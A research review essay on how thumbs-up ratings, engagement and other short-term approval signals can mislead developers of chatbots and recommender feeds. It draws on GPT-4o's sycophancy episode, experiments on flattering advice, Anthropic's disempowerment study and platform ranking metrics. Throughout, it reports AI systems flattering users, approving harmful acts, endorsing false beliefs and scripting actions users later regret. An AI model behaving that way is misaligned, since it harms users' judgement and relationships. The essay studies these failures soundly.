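The baseline was the GPT-4o then in use, not the withdrawn update. OpenAI also measured its own product and did not explain how independent the test score was of the score it had trained on. This matters because a model can learn to satisfy a particular grader, as Wen and colleagues' models may have learned to satisfy their raters. The drop in real conversations is more convincing, but OpenAI reported it only as a relative change and called it preliminary.

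OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, and many users complained that the new model was cold and had forgotten their rapport. Altman soon restored the old model for paying users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that in October he announced a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

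Keep4o campaigners wanted several different things. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses posts by users who had spent months learning the model's quirks and building their work around them. Some described GPT-4o's removal as a blow to their business, others as losing a trusted colleague. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment from a user who said the model's warmth had changed their daily life. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites an analysis in which about 27% of Keep4o posts showed clear emotional attachment. Most posts did not, so it would be wrong to treat the campaign as a demand for flattery.

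OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, apart from a short extension for some business customers, and kept it available to outside developers. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That may understate its popularity, because only paying users could choose it. If the share refers to ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, it comes to about 800,000 people. According to The Decoder, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also withdrew the model because officials had found its potential for harm difficult to contain. In June 2026 a group of 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

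### Approval on the day and months later

The April episode is good evidence that short-term approval can mislead a developer. Ratings, side-by-side choices and return visits all favored a version that OpenAI abandoned after a weekend. The episode is weaker evidence that people like flattery at first and regret it later, because the complaints began almost at once.

One explanation is that people enjoy a compliment at first but find it grating by the twentieth time, which fits OpenAI's admission that it had neglected how interactions change over time. But daily returns also rose in the A/B test, so the novelty had not worn off for everybody during the test. Perhaps the people who complained in public were not the people who had pressed thumbs-up. Many may also have been reacting to screenshots of other people's conversations, and readers have no reason to enjoy praise meant for a stranger.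 OpenAI published nothing that would show which of these explanations is right.

User complaints led OpenAI to correct the problem quickly because the fault was obvious and affected nearly everyone. Complaints work much less well when the people at risk are pleased with the chatbot. One of OpenAI's first warnings came in March 2025, when Altman and others received a run of enthusiastic emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, and a distressed person who returned every day would have counted as a success in its usage figures.

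Those cases concern people's long-term interests, but they cannot show what the April update did, because it was in general use for only about four days and several of the cases involve the versions before or after it. The reports also have no comparison group, unlike experiments on flattering advice. Other users credit the model with helping them, including a man who told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide.

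The campaign to keep GPT-4o is more relevant to reflective interests than thumbs-up ratings are. Its supporters had used the model for months, had tried its replacement and could read the criticism of it, so their preference is much closer to a considered judgment. Still, attachment to the model may have shaped that judgment, and a lasting preference does not guarantee a good outcome. Harrison Dupré's *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* describes a lawsuit in which a family alleges that a 40-year-old man was relieved when GPT-4o returned and later killed himself after conversations with it.

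OpenAI has responded to the disagreement by letting users set ChatGPT's tone, including how warm it is. Users who pick a setting have at least decided in advance what sort of replies to receive, which a thumbs-up on one reply cannot record. But they may not know what else the setting changes. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models trained to be warmer gave wrong answers about 7.6 percentage points more often, and about 11 points more often when the user had stated a belief.

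## Advice that users rate highly and may later regret

OpenAI saw that users liked the flattering GPT-4o, but it published no measurement of how the flattery affected their judgement. Personal advice is a good place to study this, since somebody who asks whether they treated a friend badly may act on the answer the same day. Some researchers have run randomised experiments on such advice, and others have searched real conversations for signs that people later regretted it.

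### How often models take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied social sycophancy, their term for affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image. If someone says "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies that they did what was right for them, the reply both contradicts and flatters them. Tests that count agreement with factual mistakes would miss this.

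The researchers put three sets of prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Another language model judged whether each answer explicitly approved or disapproved of what the user had done. The first set was 3,027 general requests for advice. People who answered such requests approved 39% of the time, and the models' rate was on average 48% higher. This probably means 48 percentage points, because the researchers treat the second set the same way and the human rate there was zero. The second set was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer of every post the researchers picked, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The third set was 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models approved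 of 47%.

These percentages leave out answers that took no explicit side. For the median model, only 885 answers in the first set and 1,432 in the third took a side, so roughly one answer in ten explicitly approved of a harmful act. But an answer that helps without comment can also work as approval, so Cheng and colleagues describe the explicit count as conservative in the 2025 preprint of the paper.

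The approval often sounded neutral. One user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. The reply called the behavior "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship, according to Stanford's account of the research, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026).

### What one agreeable conversation changes

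Cheng and Lee's team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum, where readers had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or sided with the Reddit readers, and wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like. The second varied whether the researchers said it came from a person or an AI. In the third, 800 people discussed a real past conflict of their own over eight turns with an agreeable or a critical chatbot.

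The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the agreeable reply than after the critical one. All scales run from 1 to 7.

| What participants rated | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
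| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning with a similar question | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, people who got agreeable replies felt about 25% more in the right than those who got critical ones, were 10% less willing to repair the relationship and were 13% more likely to come back to the AI. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an agreeable one. Agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect.

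Neither the tone of a reply nor its stated source significantly changed how far people's judgements shifted. Participants trusted a reply less and rated it lower when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A setting that makes a chatbot less warm would therefore probably not remove the effect if the chatbot still approved of what the user did.

According to Stanford, participants judged the agreeable and critical AI systems objective at the same rate. Some called the agreeable replies "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, participants who saw the adviser as more objective also shifted further towards believing they were in the right. Immediate ratings fail here because people cannot mark down a bias they do not notice, much as Wen and colleagues' raters missed faults in the programs they checked. Dan Jurafsky, the paper's senior researcher, said that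 users know models flatter them but do not know that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often read neutral replies as approval. A one-point gap could therefore mean that flattery made people surer of themselves, or that criticism made them think again. Flattery would have caused harm only in the first case, although in the second a flattering assistant would still deprive users of criticism that could make them reconsider.

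Nobody had established who was at fault in the conflicts that people discussed in the live chats. According to the 2025 preprint, the researchers steered participants towards ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, partly to spare them distress. Some participants may have been right, and making peace does not always serve the person who apologises, for instance when the other person has mistreated them. The measurements also stopped at the end of the session, and the "dependence" in the title is based on what people said about using the model again. Finding out whether anyone later lost a friend, or wished that the chatbot had been blunter, would require research that follows people over time.

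### Three weeks of agreement

Cheng and Lee joined a larger team that followed people for longer and added a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. For the neutral version, a second pass through the model removed any approving language from its replies. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, so that easy approval might do harm.

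Session after session, people who used the agreeable chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people who used either of the other chatbots. They also said they were more likely to act on the advice. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

Other measures were less favourable. The agreeable group still leaned towards friends and family over the chatbot for personal advice, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than the neutral group did. Satisfaction with real-life social interactions averaged 5.51 in the agreeable group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the neutral group was more satisfied than about 58% of the agreeable group.

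Participants did not spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the agreeable group, the gap was only 0.13, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single agreeable conversation led participants to expect that making a friend, partner or relative understand them would take more effort, and to feel that they had already talked the matter through enough.

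The drop in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs replicating. They found no significant difference between the agreeable and neutral groups in intellectual humility, in how well people felt other humans understood them, or in emotional well-being.

Comparisons with the neutral chatbot also help in interpreting the Science experiments. Participants who talked to the agreeable chatbot were more certain of their views than those who talked to the challenging one, but no more certain than those who talked to the neutral one. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, compared with a neutral conversation, an agreeable one did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more or make them worse at taking that person's perspective. This suggests that some of the effect in the Science experiments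 came from critical replies prompting people to reconsider. But the experiments asked different questions, so they do not show how much.

People may also choose agreement knowingly. Ibrahim's team let 500 participants talk briefly with all three chatbots, without labels, and pick one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. They seem to have wanted to feel understood, without mistaking comfort for good advice, and a thumbs-up from them would have recorded that preference accurately.

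The researchers asked 228 other people which kinds of support they valued from whom, and these people wanted emotional support and validation far more from friends and family than from AI. This hints at a conflict between what people choose in the moment and what they would want on reflection, though someone can prefer a friend's sympathy and still enjoy a chatbot's. The 500 choosers weren't told how three weeks of agreement might affect their satisfaction with their friends, and the researchers propose testing whether such a warning would change people's choices.

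### Following advice and feeling no better

A chatbot's advice affects someone's life mainly if they act on it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether people do. They asked 2,302 British adults to talk for 20 minutes with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, not the one that OpenAI withdrew. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies.

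Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The share stayed above 60% even for high-stakes advice. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few participants adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons.

The researchers detected no special benefit from following the advice. They combined answers to questionnaires on subjects from mood to sleep into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Giving the model personal information about the user raised well-being slightly compared with leaving it out, but not above the level of the hobby group.

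At the follow-up, people who had acted on the advice rated its effect on how they felt about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had not. The gap was just as large in the hobby group. Perhaps acting on any suggestion lifts people's mood, or perhaps people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better anyway. So ratings that a company collects from its users three weeks later can also mislead if there is no comparison group.

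The lack of a gain is not evidence of harm. In every condition, including the hobby group, 6% to 8% of participants crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety symptoms by the follow-up. The researchers filtered out replies that a safety model flagged as harmful, so participants received safer advice than ordinary users might.

The measures also have limits in the other direction. Participants self-reported whether they had followed the advice. The experiment had no group that used no AI, so it cannot show whether both kinds of conversation helped equally or neither did. General well-being after three weeks is a crude measure of whether advice was good, since someone who was right to leave a job may feel worse by then if they are still looking for another. Each participant had only one conversation, so the result is weak evidence about people who consult a chatbot every day.

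### Thumbs-up ratings in real conversations

Experiments can randomly assign people to chatbots, but they capture few of the rarer, more serious cases. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for these cases in conversations with Claude. Sharma worked on the study with a colleague at Anthropic and two outside researchers. The team calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

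A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They define three kinds:

- Reality distortion potential arises when a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, as when the assistant confirms that the government is plotting against them.
- Value judgement distortion potential arises when the user hands moral judgement to the assistant, for example by asking it whether they are a good person.
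- Action distortion potential arises when the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, for example by sending a partner a message that the assistant wrote word for word.

The potential for harm is not itself harm. A doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions has the same kind of influence, but the patient loses out only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers best. This standard is close to the person's reflective interest because it involves accurate beliefs and values of their own. However, the researchers want people to discover those values for themselves and do not define them as what an ideal thinker would choose. The standard has less bearing on long-term interest.

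The researchers used two separate collections of conversations:

| | Random sample | Rated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.5 million | More than 500,000 |
| Period | 12 to 19 December 2025 | Late 2024 to late 2025 |
| How a conversation got in | By chance | The user pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| What it was used for | How common each kind of potential is | Trends over time and approval rates |

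Severe potential was rare in the random sample, and the most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Claude models classified the conversations, and on a test set, over 95% of their severity ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Ratings within one level can still include confusion between mild and moderate, which is the cutoff used for the figures by topic.

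Among the rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds. The researchers also looked for what they call actualised disempowerment, meaning signs in the transcript that the user had actually taken on a false belief or acted against their own values. Approval was again above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but it was substantially below average when they seemed to have acted on distorted value judgements or let the assistant script their actions.

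The random sample from December contained no detectable case of actualised value judgement distortion. The researchers' approval rate for such cases comes from a different set of conversations, which covers a longer period and includes only people who chose to give feedback, so it may contain more problems. The two results are compatible, but the absence of cases in December suggests that the low approval rate may rest on few examples.

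The low ratings also result partly from the method, because the classifier often recognises a distorted action by the user's regret. Users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Somebody who returns to complain is likely to press thumbs-down. The classifier can similarly recognise a false belief by the user's gratitude, such as when they tell Claude that it has opened their eyes, and grateful people press thumbs-up. The ratings therefore don't independently confirm that people dislike one kind of distortion and enjoy the other. They show only that users can rate the assistant poorly once they have seen what happened, which is the idea behind deliberately collecting hindsight ratings.

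The higher approval for conversations with mere potential avoids this problem but has others. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have approved of a useful paragraph and ignored the verdict on their partner. The researchers also could not see how the same person would have rated an answer that left the decision to the user. The pattern did not come only from subjects that people tend to rate highly, since the researchers found it in every subject area.

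### What a reward model does with such answers

Thumbs-up ratings matter for training only if the reward model picks up the same bias. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 3,600 artificial conversations with Claude's help and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering reply. They sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had the reward model pick the best from increasingly large groups of these answers, a kind of selection that Shapira and colleagues also used.

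For comparison, they used two artificial judges, one that picked a disempowering answer whenever it could and one that avoided them whenever it could. If half of all sampled answers are disempowering, the first judge picks one from a set of eight 99.6% of the time (1 − 0.5⁸), because it fails only when all eight are harmless. The second picks one only 0.4% of the time. A judge with no preference picks one 50% of the time, however many answers it chooses from.

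Stronger selection with Anthropic's reward model changed the rate of disempowering answers little, much as with the judge that had no preference. The reward model's training had apparently weakened the lean toward such answers in raw user approval without reversing it. Reassuringly, selection with this model did little to amplify disempowering answers, but it would also leave any tendency the assistant already had to give them largely in place.

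The result covers one company's reward model on prompts that the researchers picked to be difficult. They selected among finished answers and did not retrain the assistant. Their grader also counted a direct answer to a moral question as disempowering, but not a refusal or a question about what the user valued. Many people who ask "was I wrong?" want to know, and would find those responses evasive.

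### A wish to defer

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings might reflect either a weakness in training on short-term preferences or "a robust human desire to defer". Users in these conversations were seldom pushed into anything. They asked for verdicts and scripts, replied with words like "perfect" and rarely objected.

If that desire is robust, the ratings may match what users would endorse on reflection. A shy person who lets Claude write an apology, sends it and would happily do so again has delegated a decision without acting against their values. The researchers accept this and say deference is harmful only when it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions that don't fit the person. But the people who wrote that a message "wasn't me" had also asked for the script, and presumably liked it when they sent it, so the two kinds of user look the same when they make the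 request.

Asking users again once they know the outcome could distinguish advice they regret from advice they still value. The transcripts can't do this, because the researchers analysed each conversation separately and only some people return to the same chat to report what happened.

### People who never recognise the harm

Asking users later would still miss some who were harmed. In one group of about 50 conversations from the random sample, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other distortions that Claude had endorsed, such as coordinated surveillance by the police or a romantic interest's hidden feelings. Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money. Most said they still held these beliefs and expressed no regret. If asked to rate the advice a month later, they might well have given it another thumbs-up and taken their losses as proof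 that the plot was real.

These users have a reflective interest that they cannot report. A person who wrongly thinks they are being followed would not want an assistant to agree if they knew the truth, but they cannot say so until they give up the belief. More time does not give them the missing fact and may strengthen the belief, because these conversations tended to escalate as users built further claims on each confirmation.

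The drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues measured is hard to see for a different reason. Participants in the agreeable group could not know how satisfied they would have been after three weeks with a neutral chatbot, even though none of them were deluded. Researchers can detect a difference of 0.19 points only by comparing hundreds of randomly assigned people. An individual would have noticed, at most, that the chatbot was pleasant and friends were a little tiring, and would have rated each accordingly.

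An individual's ratings, early or late, cannot reveal this second kind of harm, but a developer can detect it with randomised trials that measure something other than satisfaction with the product. When the harm is a false belief, someone other than the user has to judge that the user is mistaken. In *Who's in Charge?*, Claude models made that judgement from single transcripts, with no way to check the facts. A person who really is being stalked would describe many of the same events as someone who wrongly believes they are, and an assistant trained to doubt every such report would fail that person when they need help.

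## Recommender systems trained on clicks and watch time

Online platforms constantly run randomised trials on their users, but mostly measure how much people use the product. Their recommender systems, which choose the next post or video for each person, learned from clicks and viewing time years before chatbots learned from ratings. YouTube and Facebook both came to doubt that these signals reflected what people valued, and changed what they rewarded.

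### How an algorithm orders a feed

An app such as Twitter, now called X, has far more posts available than anyone will read. For each candidate post, a model predicts how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, share it or keep looking at it. A common way to combine the predictions is to multiply each by a weight that the company has chosen and add up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

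Recommender systems put the posts with the highest scores at the top. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

Changing the weights on predicted likes and comments can reverse a ranking even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a cousin's holiday photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For an angry post about immigration, the chances are 5% and 4%. If a like and a comment count equally, the photo ranks higher, with a score of 0.21 to the post's 0.09. If a comment counts 30 times as much as a like, the angry post ranks higher, with 1.25 to the photo's 0.50.

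The model that makes these predictions does a similar job to a reward model, but it predicts what one person will do rather than which answer raters would judge better. It also ranks posts by other people, who can change what they write once they learn what the algorithm rewards. Milli and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, which a company infers from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked.

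### YouTube's move from clicks to surveys

In 2008 YouTube ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone the same ones. It then began to personalise its recommendations, relying heavily on clicks. YouTube's own history, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, describes how this failed. A tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on one promising title after another and find only people in their bedrooms talking about the match, but the system counted each click as a success.

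In 2012 YouTube switched its target to watch time and explained the change to video makers in a post titled *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (YouTube, 2012). The old system had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, including those with suggestive thumbnail images, whether or not anyone kept watching. The new one favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever the person watched afterwards. Views immediately fell by 20%, but time spent watching rose. YouTube soon extended the change to its search results.

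YouTube took the extra viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found, and noted that it also gave its partners more chances to earn revenue. Watch time was probably a better measure than clicks, since people rarely sit through a video that tricked them into clicking. But it doesn't distinguish an evening someone enjoyed from one they wish they had spent differently. In the company's history, the writer later admits this, saying he sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

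YouTube therefore added a measure called valued watch time. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts their time on it as valued only if they give four or five. Most people never see a survey for most videos, so the company trained a model to predict their ratings, and it holds back some real answers to check the predictions. A Google document groups YouTube's signals into appeal (whether people click), engagement (how long they watch) and satisfaction (likes, dislikes and surveys). In 2025 a YouTube representative still described the system this way, telling Search Engine Journal that the company tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do.

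It is harder to tell how much the surveys matter, because YouTube says the importance of each signal varies from viewer to viewer and gives no weights. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, argues that the evidence suggests YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. Its research on YouTube's user controls found that people often watched videos they did not want the system to recommend again. Some described these videos as "guilty pleasures", some had fallen for clickbait, and some had clicked by accident. Judged by watch time, the guilty pleasures would count as successes, and accidental clicks that people quickly abandoned would probably count as failures.

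### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a change to News Feed, the stream of posts where its users spent most of their time. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, said the aim was more connecting with people and less "consuming media in isolation" (Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*). The ranking already used reactions, comments and shares. Mosseri said Facebook would now also predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends, and show those higher.

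Zuckerberg cited research that watching passively was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected users to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. Fortune (2018) reported that time spent fell by roughly 5%.

Internal documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal showed that Facebook had a further motive when it accepted less use of its product for the sake of users' well-being, which seems to be what critics of engagement ask for. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people would eventually stop using the site. That December the company quickly settled on a new metric, "meaningful social interactions", according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*.

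Facebook's metric gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. It had some evidence for these choices. The broadcaster KEYT reported that the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about whom they were interacting with than about whether they did so through a comment or a share.

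Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

One reason is that an angry comment earned as many points as a friendly one. A BuzzFeed article listing things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook counted every comment as significant, these would have earned 480,000 points before any adjustment, as many as 480,000 likes. Publishers and politicians noticed, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the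 change. The survey of 69,000 people could show which interactions they valued, but not what publishers would post once comments earned so many points.

Facebook's data scientists proposed removing a boost for posts that were likely to travel through long chains of reshares. In early tests this reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 the company applied the change to civic and health information. Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it if it substantially reduced meaningful social interactions. Within about two years of adopting that measure, the company was protecting it as it might once have protected clicks or viewing time. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

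Facebook disputed parts of this account. A spokesman said political divisions had grown for decades before Facebook existed, and an engineering executive said any algorithm would promote some harmful content. BuzzFeed's chief executive, who complained to Facebook about the change, also had a commercial reason, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13%. The journalists do not say how many users thought their feeds had got worse, or by how much.

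### An audit of Twitter's timeline

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their personalised timeline and hid the page while it did so. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about these tweets, usually about 20 in total, in random order.

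The chronological timeline is a useful baseline because it already reflects whom people choose to follow. Earlier studies found that emotional posts attract more engagement, but people may simply follow emotional accounts. Even a difference from the chronological timeline could mean only that users like the more emotional tweets from those accounts, so the researchers also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

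The table shows how tweets from the personalised timeline differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. They made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08. Readers felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions the survey covered. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their algorithms bring people back, and good moods should help with that.

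Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets that the algorithm chose, so predicted engagement was a somewhat useful guide to what they wanted. For politics, though, it did worse than no ranking, since participants wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the most recent political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the personalised timeline, so a company that looked only at those experiments would have concluded that the timeline was simply an improvement.

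Milli and colleagues then constructed a hypothetical timeline based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, more happiness, and less partisanship and hostility.

The drawback of ranking tweets by what readers said they wanted was that almost all of the reduction in hostility came from tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common as under Twitter's ranking, and readers saw fewer tweets from political opponents. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two rankings. Giving people what they say they want could therefore leave them more comfortable but no less hostile. In a further version,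 the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side, but it did so partly by adding a goal that the participants had not chosen.

Stated preferences can be immediate reactions too, as when a survey participant rates an infuriating tweet they have just read. A 2023 paper by Amanda Agan and colleagues found that ranking Facebook posts by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. This fits the view that clicks reflect impulse and stated preferences reflect considered judgment. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for political groups, and suggest that people may prefer their own political side deliberately as well as impulsively. Neither survey asked what people would want after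 hearing the other side's best arguments, which would come closer to their reflective interest.

The stated-preference timeline was an exploratory simulation, selected from a pool of only about 20 tweets, roughly half of which Twitter's algorithm had already picked. Civil tweets from political opponents may have been rare in that pool. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users generally, and the audit captured one moment. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that altered people's feeds for up to three months found no significant effect on how they felt about the other party, so the changes in feeling that participants reported after reading single tweets may not last. But such experiments can't show what would happen if people also stopped writing posts to suit the algorithm.

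### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Profit can explain these failures, since a platform that earns money from attention has little reason to care whether users value the time they spend on it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that the same failures can also occur when a platform wants only to make its users happy. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

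In their model, one user contains two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and if it likes that item, the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The researchers count only the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. The model has four main variables:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
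- W is the value of whatever else the user could do with the time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the researchers call its moreishness.

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. When it has had enough, the user still watches p/(1 − p) more items on average before getting free, and each of these costs W in lost time. Adding the two parts gives:

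expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value is negative, the reflective self does not open the app at all.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the user wants ten items per visit. The platform tries increasingly moreish content that is otherwise the same.

| p | Items watched | Items the user wanted | Net value to the user |
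|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | – | 0 (the user stays away) |

As p rises from 0 to 0.9, the session nearly doubles in length and loses nine-tenths of its value. The platform sees only the second column, so each increase in p up to 0.9 looks like an improvement, but beyond that the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. In this example that happens at p = 10/11, where the user watches 20 items and is no better off than if they had stayed away.

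Engagement can also mislead when the user has no impulsive self (p = 0). Suppose one feed offers items worth 4 each, of which the user wants two on average (q = 0.5), and another offers items worth 1.5 each, of which the user wants ten on average (q = 0.9). The user watches five times as much of the second feed but gets a net value of 5 from it, compared with 6 from the first. Stretching a tutorial over ten videos when two would have done has this effect. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most valuable only if it is more moreish, or if it keeps the reflective self interested for longer while giving it less value per item.

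Some moreishness can be worth having, because the features that hook people may also make the content better. If v = 2 + p and the other numbers stay the same, the user's net value rises from 10 at p = 0 to a peak of about 14.7 at p ≈ 0.68, where a session lasts about 12 items. But a platform that keeps raising engagement will reach p ≈ 0.95, where a session lasts almost 30 items and the net value is again zero.

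Engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. The researchers put a limit on the loss. If p never exceeds a, every item's value is within b of some typical value v₀, and a session with the best content lasts T items on average, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

2bT + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

With a and b both 0.1, v₀ = 2 and T = 10, that is about 2.2 out of a possible 10 or so, nearly all of it from the differences in value. A service for recipes or train times might meet these conditions, since users have little reason to stay once they have what they came for.

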